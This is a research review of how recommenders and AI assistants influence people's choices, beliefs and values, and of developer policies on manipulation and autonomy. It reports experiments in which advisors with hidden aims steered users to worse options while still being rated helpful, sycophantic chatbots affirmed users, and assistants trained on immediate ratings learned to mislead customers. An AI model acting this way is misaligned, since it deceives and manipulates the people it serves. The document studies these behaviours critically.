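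If the explanation is correct, people's behaviour changed for two months without any change in their tastes. This is a problem for the test we used on Ruth, undoing a change and seeing what she does. The feed didn't go back to how it had been when the platform stopped boosting the reminders, because the recommender had learned from what people watched in the meantime. The X users' lists of followed accounts cause the same problem, much as new fridges did for the research on home energy reports.

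Luo and colleagues say the new recommendations better matched what users wanted, but they judge this by what people watched. Someone can watch more videos at three in the morning while wishing they were asleep. They didn't ask users about this, and they acknowledge that the effect on users' welfare is an open question.

### Narrower and broader tastes

People often worry that recommenders narrow our tastes. This could mean that each person consumes a smaller variety of things or that everyone consumes the same things, and one can happen without the other. Suppose four friends each listen only to a different local band. A recommender introduces them all to the same famous singer, and each now splits their time equally between the singer and their band. Each friend's listening has become more varied, but half of the group's listening now goes to the same singer.

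In a Spotify experiment that David Holtz and colleagues reported in 2020, some users saw podcasts picked for them personally, while others saw popular ones. Personal recommendations increased the number of podcasts people played by about 29%, but made each person's choices about 12% less varied. They also made choices differ more from one listener to another.

The result also depends on what we compare a recommender with. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, people would watch 12% less, and with less variety. Going back to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would cut viewing by 4% and also reduce variety. Random recommendations would cut viewing by 16% and barely increase variety.

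Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, argue that studies also disagree because many compare people at a single time. They simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real records from Amazon and Last.fm. The simulated users followed recommendations with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves. By the end, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption, especially of music. But each user's consumption became steadily less varied over time. In the Amazon simulations, purchases were also more concentrated on popular products when users relied more on recommendations.

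The steady narrowing is less worrying than it sounds, because at least some of it must come from how Barlacchi and colleagues modelled people's own choices. They report it for every probability of following recommendations, and the probabilities they simulated included zero. When a simulated user chose freely, 40% of the options were things that user had already bought or played most often.

Their measure of variety is also a little odd. The Gini coefficient is 0 when someone consumes each of their items equally often, and it approaches 1 as a few of many items dominate. Someone who buys coffee eight times and tea and cocoa once each scores about 0.47. But someone who only ever buys coffee scores 0, the same as someone who buys all three equally often, because the measure leaves out products that a person never buys.

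Even a perfect measure of variety would describe only what people consume, which can narrow without their tastes changing. If Ruth used to listen to whatever was on the radio and now listens only to polyphony, she may have stopped liking other music, or she may have found the music she would always have liked best.

### What nobody has measured

Many of these difficulties arise because researchers don't know what people believed before they chose. Platforms record clicks, viewing times and ratings, but *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) points out that ordinary use doesn't produce data on users' expectations. Without such data, researchers struggle to tell whether someone has learned that a film suits tastes they already had or has acquired a taste for that sort of film.

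A study that could show a preference shift would have to start with people who are new to a platform. Researchers would ask them what they like, what they expect from various items and how they would be willing to let a recommender influence them. A randomly chosen half would start using the platform while the other half waited. After a year, everyone would get a new account with no subscriptions and a recommender that had no data about them. The researchers would give both groups the same information about a set of items, wait a month or so for habits to fade, and then ask people to choose among the items. If the groups still chose differently, a preference shift would be the best remaining explanation, because exposure, information, drift and old subscriptions would be unlikely to account for the difference.

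None of the experiments described here did all of this. Most lasted between ten days and six months, while many people have used the same feeds for years. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that nobody knows whether the effect of X's algorithm fades or grows over longer periods. The researchers also didn't show people how a recommender had changed them and ask whether they approved, so we can't tell from the results whether they would.

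Such a study would be hard for outsiders to run. People who agree to stay off a popular platform for a year are unusual, and they would probably use a rival's app in the meantime. The groups would also have to be large, because the effects may be small and people's answers vary so much. The company that owns a platform could do much of the study more easily, since it can reset accounts and recommendations, and large platforms already run randomised trials to find out what keeps people watching.

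## What AI assistants do to choices and judgment

Researchers can study assistants more easily than feeds because they can write an assistant's instructions themselves. They can tell it to favour one option for half the participants and a different option for the rest, then compare what people do. But they still have to decide what to measure. If the nurse resigns after talking to an assistant, they can record her choice, but she could have made it for several reasons. Her beliefs may have changed, so that she now thinks the training grant will cover her rent. Her preferences may have changed, so that security matters less to her than it used to. Or she may have deferred to the assistant and done what it suggested. Most experiments have measured only one or two of choice, belief, preference and deference.

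### Advisors with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle a personal problem, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The worse options included products that tied the buyer to a subscription and, for personal problems, blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI advisor for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

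Some participants had a neutral advisor that tried to help them. Others had an advisor with secret instructions, which awarded it 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular worse option and none if the user preferred the best one. A third group's advisor had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips. These are the results for the personal problems:

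| | Neutral advisor | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Called the advisor helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The effect was larger for products. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the version published in PNAS in September 2026 reports that a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight, and raised the share of people who did so by up to 38 percentage points. Adding the tactics made no reliable difference. So giving an assistant an aim that conflicts with its users' aims may be enough to manipulate them, without the company teaching it how.

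Sabour and colleagues measured how people ranked the options, but much of the change in rankings probably reflected a change in beliefs. One of the worse products in each shopping decision didn't exist. A person who came to rank it first believed something false, and would presumably stop favoring the product after learning the truth. The decisions were also imaginary, and nobody asked participants to rank the options again a month later.

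In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better whatever the investor wanted. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in the result. Human advisors with a financial incentive also influenced participants, but significantly less.

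Advice from the same chatbot greatly improved some people's investment choices and worsened others'. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that among people investing smaller amounts, only about 28% chose the better fund without advice, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss. With good advice from the chatbot, more than 74% did. Among people investing larger amounts, over 87% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after misleading advice. The chatbot must have changed these choices through false beliefs or deference, because no preference about investing would favour the worse fund.

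Similar effects occur in real decisions. The Commonplace (2026), a digest of new research, describes a trial in which a conversational shopping assistant tripled the share of people who chose sponsored products. Simple labels didn't remove the effect.

### Experts working with an honest agent

Sabour's advisors could mislead people, but an assistant can also steer them without saying anything false. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in their 2026 paper *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 professional analysts to work out whether an advisory service had helped the members of an imaginary farming cooperative, and whether the cooperative should expand or close the service. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs programs.

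The analysts had to make four decisions with no single right answer. For example, they could measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield relative to costs, and they could count every farm equally or give large farms more weight. The researchers tossed a coin for each decision to choose which side the agent would favour. In hidden instructions, they told the agent to make the best honest case for that side. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, they also told it not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

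Analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent opposed it, a difference of 72 percentage points. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The agent's effect on their final recommendation was 17 points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the four decisions also affect the final recommendation, because they change the estimate of how much the service helped. In an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent took on these decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

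Afterwards, the analysts correctly recalled most of what they had decided, and over half thought they had contributed more to the final recommendation than the agent had. When the researchers asked them to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Herdagdelen and colleagues measured choices and deference, and we have no reason to think anyone came to care about yield per hectare for its own sake. The analysts may also have been right to listen to the agent. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) reports that eleven others chose to work without it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The eleven weren't a random sample, so they may have been worse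 analysts to begin with, but following the agent doesn't seem to have made anyone's work sloppy.

But the agent would have argued just as honestly for the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way. The researchers tossed a separate coin for each analyst and decision, so the agent's influence had no overall direction. A commercial model would probably lean the same way for all its users, so a thousand analysts might agree mainly because they had asked the same model, even though each felt they had reached their own view.

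The trial was small, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but a 72-point effect is far too large for either fact to explain.

### Why donations didn't change

Another trial found no effect on behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some participants discussed the question with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice.

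| | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| No advice | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the trial couldn't rule out a moderate effect. From the figures in the table, talking to ChatGPT could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by about £1. Participants rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations in each case.

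The result seems to conflict with the trials of hidden aims and honest agents. One explanation is that nobody had told this chatbot which way to steer users. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90. It also affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors, and never openly challenged anyone.

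An advisor that agrees with everyone can't move the average far. Suppose three people plan to give £0, £30 and £60, and the advisor tells each that their plan is reasonable. The average stays at £30, though each person may feel surer. An advisor with an aim would push all three in the same direction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports this explanation. An AI system and professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus, and people who talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than those who talked to the fundraisers. The use of real money therefore can't fully explain why donations stayed the same in the lottery.

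People may also have had firmer views about their own money than about imaginary products. Those who got advice had said beforehand how much they expected to give, and these amounts explained more than two thirds of the variation in what they gave. But the analysts' prior views didn't protect them very well, and giving away part of £1 is easier than giving away part of £97. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could repeat the lottery and give the chatbot a secret aim in a random half of the conversations.

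A chatbot can affect people by agreeing with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarises work by Myra Cheng's group, which found that flattering chatbots endorsed users almost 50% more often than people judging the same situations did. Users trusted these chatbots more, became surer that they themselves were right, and were less willing to repair a quarrel. Maier and colleagues object that most of the human judgments came from Reddit, a discussion site where people like to argue. In their own trial, which avoids that problem, the chatbot was still more agreeable than people.

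### Opinions, values and what lasts

Assistants that help people write can change opinions without giving any advice. In experiments with over 2,500 people, described in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking while the software suggested how to continue. When the suggestions favored one side, participants' opinions moved toward it. They didn't notice, and warning them beforehand or telling them about the bias afterwards didn't help. The suggestions changed opinions more than the same content shown as plain text, so part of the effect seems to come from writing with them. An opinion on fracking combines beliefs about its risks with preferences about how to weigh them, and the experiments don't show which of these changed.

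Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to measuring preferences. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers facing real dilemmas and to fill in a standard questionnaire about which values mattered most to them. Some participants first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told these assistants to support people's thinking without making recommendations or promoting any value. A control group read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had produced.

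People who had talked to any of the three assistants gave more weight to personal values, such as their own success, relative to social ones. They differed from the control group by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI system. This wasn't a preference shift, because it didn't outlast the moment of choice. But some choices are hard to undo. If the nurse sent her resignation letter straight after such a conversation, she might not be able to withdraw it when her old priorities returned an hour later.

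Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgments. Their judgments shifted and stayed changed for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. However, a changed judgment about one case doesn't necessarily mean that someone's general values have changed, and two weeks is short compared with how long people use assistants.

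In a talk called *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen described one of the few longer trials, run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute randomly assigned about 3,500 people to versions of an assistant that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user, and followed the participants for a month. According to a summary of the talk, people came to want more of the AI's company while enjoying it less, and they became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking versions. Emotional conversations with the assistant brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

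Of these studies, this one offers the best evidence of a preference shift. New information can't easily explain why people would want more of something they were enjoying less. Habit might explain it, and so might Stigler and Becker's model of addiction, in which people use more of something because each dose does less for them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to take the assistant away for a while and see whether people still wanted it.

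### What people ask for in real conversations

Experiments show what assistants can do to people, but not how often it happens. To measure that, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. The paper defines someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Losing a skill doesn't by itself meet this definition. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation isn't disempowered, and neither is the woman who stops learning a language because her app translates it, provided she still understands her situation and lives by her own values.

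A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. A Claude model rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe. For example, the rating would be none if a user asked whether their partner was manipulative and the assistant helped them think it through, but severe if the user said they trusted only the assistant's ethical guidance.

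| Type of potential | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. In most such conversations, people asked what to do or what to write, and the assistant told them without pushing them. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to agree emphatically with something the user already suspected.

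Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had actually been affected, such as regret at sending a message the assistant had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no clear cases of distorted value judgments. That isn't surprising, since someone whose values had changed would have little reason to complain. The ratings are rough. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

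Among the conversations they rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Anthropic reports that the approval rate fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted someone else's value judgments, but not when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical, but the pattern matters because developers train assistants on people's approval. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the program that scores answers in such training. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but on artificial requests it sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential.

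The study measured deference and the risk of false beliefs, but it didn't determine whether anyone's preferences had changed. It also can't show why moderate and severe cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Assistants may have changed, or people may have begun to trust them with more personal questions.

### Seeing one's own record

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people phrase such questions. They say people use an assistant as an oracle when they ask it for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", rather than for help in reaching one, such as what might affect whether the criticism was fair. Fifty-two Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters let the researchers' software classify their message histories, a total of 140,834 messages from up to four years. Oracle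 requests became steadily more common over that time.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of request to their assistants. Before they saw their records, they ranked asking for different perspectives on a moral question second among their uses, but it was second to last. Their most common use was asking the assistant to decide for them, which they had ranked fourth.

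After seeing their records, 35 people said they were surprised. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 said they used it about the right amount. Nineteen said they intended to rely less on its verdicts. When the researchers asked how an assistant should respond to personal questions, 24 people wanted a balance between direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and six leaned towards being told what to do.

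These answers are about meta-preferences, which almost nobody else has asked assistants' users about. They are also quite weak evidence. The software labelled the two kinds of request "tell me what to think or do" and "help me work it out myself", and people may have been reluctant to admit to the first. Nobody checked whether the 19 changed their habits. Asking for a verdict also doesn't mean following it. Cheng and colleagues point out that people sometimes toss a coin and learn from their disappointment what they wanted, and the nurse could use the answer to "Should I resign?" in the same way.

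How much people defer also depends on the assistant. Using data from another study of 1,015 people, Cheng and colleagues found that assistants biased towards a particular perspective led people to make more oracle requests. An assistant may therefore create part of the demand its makers cite when they say that people simply want to be told what to do.

People's own accounts are often much more positive. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. Most said AI had made them more able to shape their lives, and this mattered more to them than its mistakes. One business owner kept using her chatbot even after it said it would make a presentation for investors and then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting.

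Some of these gains were clearly real and widened people's effective options. One man photographed a broken door, found out what the part was called, and fixed it. A father of an autistic child learned enough to judge whether clinicians knew their subject. But Beacock and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google, warn that feeling more capable isn't the same as being more capable. People who had gained nothing would also probably not have become daily users. Those who felt they had gained most tended to have unstable lives and little support. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations with vulnerable users, so some of the same people may be gaining the most and running the greatest risk.

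In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on chatbots described letting chatbots make decisions for them, and one felt unable to decide anything without consulting a chatbot first. In an earlier trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which Maier and colleagues cite, people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice, but their well-being didn't improve.

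### Feeling helped and feeling in charge

Companies often ask users whether an answer was helpful, so it would be convenient if the reply showed whether the assistant had served them. Sabour's figures allow a rough check. Suppose that half of all shopping advisors are neutral and half have a hidden aim without special tactics. In the trial, 97.5% of people with a neutral advisor called it helpful, and so did 86.8% of those whose advisor had a hidden aim. So if someone calls their advisor helpful, the chance that it has a hidden aim is

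86.8 / (86.8 + 97.5) = 47%

This is hardly lower than the 50% we started with. Among people who didn't call their advisor helpful, the chance is 13.2 / (13.2 + 2.5) = 84%. Praise is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of advisor someone had, but a lack of praise is a good reason to investigate. For the personal problems, a lack of praise isn't informative either, because the two kinds of advisor got nearly the same ratings. Ratings were no better a guide to influence in the other experiments that compared the two. Teng's participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and in Rahman's experiment, people's opinions of the assistant didn't predict whose values had changed.

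It helps to wait before asking users to rate an assistant. Anthropic's users became less positive once they seemed to have acted on an assistant's words and regretted it. But a later rating is useful only if people find out what went wrong. Someone who sends an unkind message soon sees how the other person takes it, but someone who adopts a conspiracy theory may never discover the mistake. And if the assistant has changed what a user values, the user will judge the result by those new values however long we wait.

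A feeling of ownership is an even less reliable sign of independence. More than half the analysts felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's, although coin tosses had settled most of the decisions behind it. Experts also misjudge such influences without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing listing prices that the researchers had altered. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents said they had relied on their professional judgment.

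The feeling that a decision is one's own still matters. An analyst who understands an argument and can defend it owns the conclusion in one sense, wherever the argument came from, just as people own opinions they got from books. If the nurse felt that a decision wasn't hers, she would have good reason to reconsider it. But feeling that it is hers shows only that she accepts it, not whether she would have accepted the opposite just as easily. Researchers could test this with the analysts because they had given different people opposite advice. The nurse has heard only one side, so she would have to ask for the best case for staying in her job and see whether it persuades her too.

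## Designing an assistant that widens choice

Suppose a nurse tells an assistant that night shifts are wearing her out and asks whether to resign. The assistant could give her the case for staying without being asked. But she may want only a quick opinion, so the assistant's developers have to decide what a good reply looks like.

In the simplest reply, the assistant recommends that she resign, because her health matters more than any job and hospitals are always short of nurses.

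Or the assistant could list her options without giving an opinion. It would say that she could stay, cut her hours, move to another ward or resign, and give one advantage and one drawback of each in about the same number of words.

Or it could start by asking what she would most like to change and how long she could manage without pay. She answers that she can't stand the nights but would miss her patients, and that her savings would last two months. The assistant then mentions a daytime post at a clinic and the training grant, neither of which she knew about. It adds that it leans towards her applying for the clinic post before she resigns, mainly because her savings are limited, and that a firm job offer elsewhere would change its view.

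| | Recommendation | Even-handed list | Questions, new options and a stated lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective options | Adds none | Adds any she had overlooked, though they may not suit her | Adds two that fit what she said |
| Honesty of method | Honest if it gives the real reasons | Says nothing false, but doesn't explain why it lists these four | Shows her the lean and the grounds for it |
| Likely endorsement | Depends on whether it guessed her priorities | Fairly likely, though she may have wanted more help | Likely, since it starts from her own answers |
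| Incentive to watch for | Agreeing with her mood wins approval | Having no opinion avoids blame | Extra questions keep her talking |
| Cost to her | Less thought of her own, and a bad result if the guess is wrong | An evening spent comparing options | Time, private details and the pull of the lean |

By Klenk's definition, the recommendation isn't manipulative if the assistant chose it to show her good reasons. But "health matters more than any job" is a claim about what she should value, and she hasn't said what she values. For small decisions, such as which bus to catch, a recommendation is usually the best reply because a wrong guess does little harm.

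The reply with questions seems best for a decision this large, but the assistant's lean can still do harm when it is stated openly. In the trial by Greubel and colleagues, the bank's chatbot was just as influential when people knew that the bank had an interest in their choice. The assistant could probably reduce this risk by giving its lean last, after the nurse has said which option she favors.

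The assistant's description of its own lean may also be wrong, because the reasons a language model gives aren't always what produced its answer. Developers can measure the lean by asking the model the same question many times, as Maier and colleagues did with the £97 prize. If it recommends resigning in 80 attempts out of 100, it leans toward resigning, even if it describes itself differently.

We can't judge the incentive behind a reply from its form. If a recruitment agency runs the assistant and earns a fee whenever a nurse changes jobs, she has reason to distrust all three replies. The reply with questions might be the most dangerous, because her answers would show the agency which arguments were likely to work on her.

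### Whether an assistant can be neutral

The assistant that wrote the even-handed list chose four options out of many, put one of them first and decided what counted as a drawback. The list can therefore steer people, although it looks like the safest reply for a developer who wants to avoid that. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* distinguishes technologies that extend people's abilities, arrange their options, imitate their judgment or act in their place. A tool that imitates judgment gives people plausible answers before they have started thinking, so they select an answer when they might have worked one out themselves. The list has this effect on the nurse even if every line of it is fair.

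In March 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it wanted neutrality because if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the rules OpenAI published that October, its models may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that a model shouldn't take a side merely because the user seems to want it to.

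Developers can check for some kinds of neutrality. Suppose two nurses describe the same job and savings to an assistant, but one obviously hopes to be told to leave and the other to stay. If the assistant gives both the same facts and options, it is neutral between them in a useful sense.

Developers can also randomise the order of a list so that it doesn't push everyone the same way. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users take whatever comes first. If resigning always comes first, all 100 resign. If the four options appear in random order, about 25 of the 100 take each one. The order still influences all 100, but it no longer favours resigning.

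It would be a mistake for an assistant to present options as equally risky when they aren't. Suppose a nurse with two months' savings and no job offer is deciding whether to resign or move to another ward. If the assistant listed a similarly mild drawback for each, it would leave out the most useful thing it could tell her, that resigning could soon leave her without money. It makes sense for the assistant to be neutral about how much security should matter to her, but not about how long her money will last. No assistant can avoid influencing people altogether, but some can treat opposing values much more evenly than others.

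### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026 has five headings, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. OpenAI says in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well where their instructions run out. Anthropic trains its assistant Claude on a long statement of Claude's intended values and behaviour. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote this statement, *Claude's Constitution*, with help from several Claude models.

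In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. This promise was one of the document's "red lines". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the red lines are unchanged.

Askell and colleagues tell Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude are not allowed to have it manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. This disclosure test would rule out what the advisors with hidden aims did in the trial by Sabour and colleagues, but not what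 Janice's father did, because he made her feel guilty openly. The rule about emotional appeals has to cover cases like his.

Both companies treat dependence as acceptable if the user would approve of it. Askell and colleagues point out that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but that the case is different if the person has said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and also care whether they have other people to turn to.

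OpenAI has a similar rule about skills, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new Model Spec with the previous one. If a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. So if the woman with the translation app had told it she wanted to learn the local language, it would offer to go through the tax letter with her. But the model shouldn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

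Both documents also protect users' judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage people to think independently. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes two ways a model can fail. A model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, is least useful where its users failed to foresee something. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how people might respond to information they lack or to more time to think, and help them reflect. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made.

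If the nurse asked a model that followed this passage to send her resignation at midnight, it could mention the grant and ask whether she would rather wait until morning, but it could not leave the letter unsent without telling her, even if it expected her to regret sending it.

These are statements of intent, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin reports that most of the rules are defaults, which users and developers can change. Mowshowitz complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

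### Alice's fast food

Carroll and colleagues begin their paper with a difficult case. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her some fast food.

Alice made the earlier request because she expected to want fast food, so it would be pointless if she could cancel it with one sentence. It was a meta-preference about which of her wants should take priority, like the smoker's request that a friend hide the cigarettes. But it is her body and her money. Her doctor may have given her good news since then, or she may have decided that one burger on her birthday is harmless. When she made the rule, she also couldn't foresee every occasion on which it would apply.

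OpenAI's new Spec contains a similar example, which 日本時事新聞 describes. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model violates the Spec if it simply places the order, because that ignores the earlier request, or if it flatly refuses, because that gives the request too much weight. It should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

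Suppose Alice makes ten such requests in a year. Eight come from cravings she will regret giving in to, and two are exceptions she would stand by. An assistant that always obeys leaves her with eight regrets, while one that always refuses leaves her with none but wrongly denies her the two exceptions. If half her cravings pass when the assistant asks her to wait, she ends up with four regrets, both exceptions and ten small delays. If the delays hardly bother her, asking is better than always obeying, and it is also better than always refusing if she minds being wrongly overruled more than twice as much as she minds a regretted burger.

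A question may not help Alice much, though, because someone with a strong craving can easily say that the exception is deliberate. It would be better to ask her, on the day she makes the rule, how she wants to be able to cancel it. She might choose a twenty-minute wait, or decide that she can change the rule before noon but not at midnight. The assistant then doesn't have to judge which of her conflicting wishes is the real one, because she has already said how she can cancel the rule.

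If she never said, the assistant should probably check once and then do as she asks. She can order the burger herself in a minute, so refusing would protect her very little and would teach her that her assistant doesn't listen. The case for a long wait would be much stronger if a gambler had given an assistant control of his savings and told it never to release them for betting.

Carroll and colleagues then make the example harder by supposing that the developers trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and that it learned to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice now eats fast food without guilt and approves of the assistant's influence, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified. Asking her whether the burger is a deliberate exception doesn't help here, because she no longer thinks of it as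 one. Her new request deserves less weight because the assistant helped to produce it. At the least, the assistant should remind her why she made the rule and what her doctor said.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to weigh the wishes of a person's earlier and later selves. They are cautiously optimistic that assistants might still help in acceptable ways, because people do this for their friends without any theory of how to do it.

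### What the assistant remembers

The assistant can follow Alice's rule only if it remembers the rule. Under the new Spec, OpenAI's models should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves. According to 日本時事新聞, the models should also distinguish what a user said from what they inferred, and make no unfounded claims about what they have stored or forgotten.

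This distinction is helpful, but it doesn't identify preferences that the assistant itself encouraged. Suppose the nurse says in January that security matters most to her. The assistant then keeps suggesting that security matters less than she thinks, until in June she says so herself. If its notes now record that she cares little about security, they are accurate and in her own words. But the assistant will use them as a reason to recommend riskier jobs, which may push her further in the same direction.

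The notes could guard against this by including the date of each remark and whether the user or the assistant first raised the subject. The nurse would then see that she said one thing in January and another in June, after the assistant had brought up security nine times. She should also be able to get a second answer that ignores her history. If the two answers differ, she can ask which of her supposed preferences caused the difference and delete any she doesn't recognise.

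### Training for later approval

Developers commonly train assistants on how people rate an answer just after reading it. Sharma and colleagues found that approval tends to fall once people seem to have acted on bad advice, so developers could collect ratings later, for example by asking the nurse after six months whether the reply had helped her.

Late ratings take a long time to collect, and they depend a lot on luck. Suppose 50% of people are glad of their decision after an ordinary reply and 60% after a better one. The developer would need ratings from nearly 400 people for each kind of reply to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of evidence. An immediate rating takes seconds, and far more people would give one.

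In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a method in which simulated customers of a shopping assistant learned how their purchase would probably turn out before they rated the assistant. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead customers about what products could do, but one trained on the better-informed ratings did so much less often. In a trial with real people, the assistant trained on better-informed ratings also helped them reach their goals more often. The method works only as well as the developer can predict consequences, and it is easier to predict the result of buying a television that lacks a feature than the course of a nurse's career.

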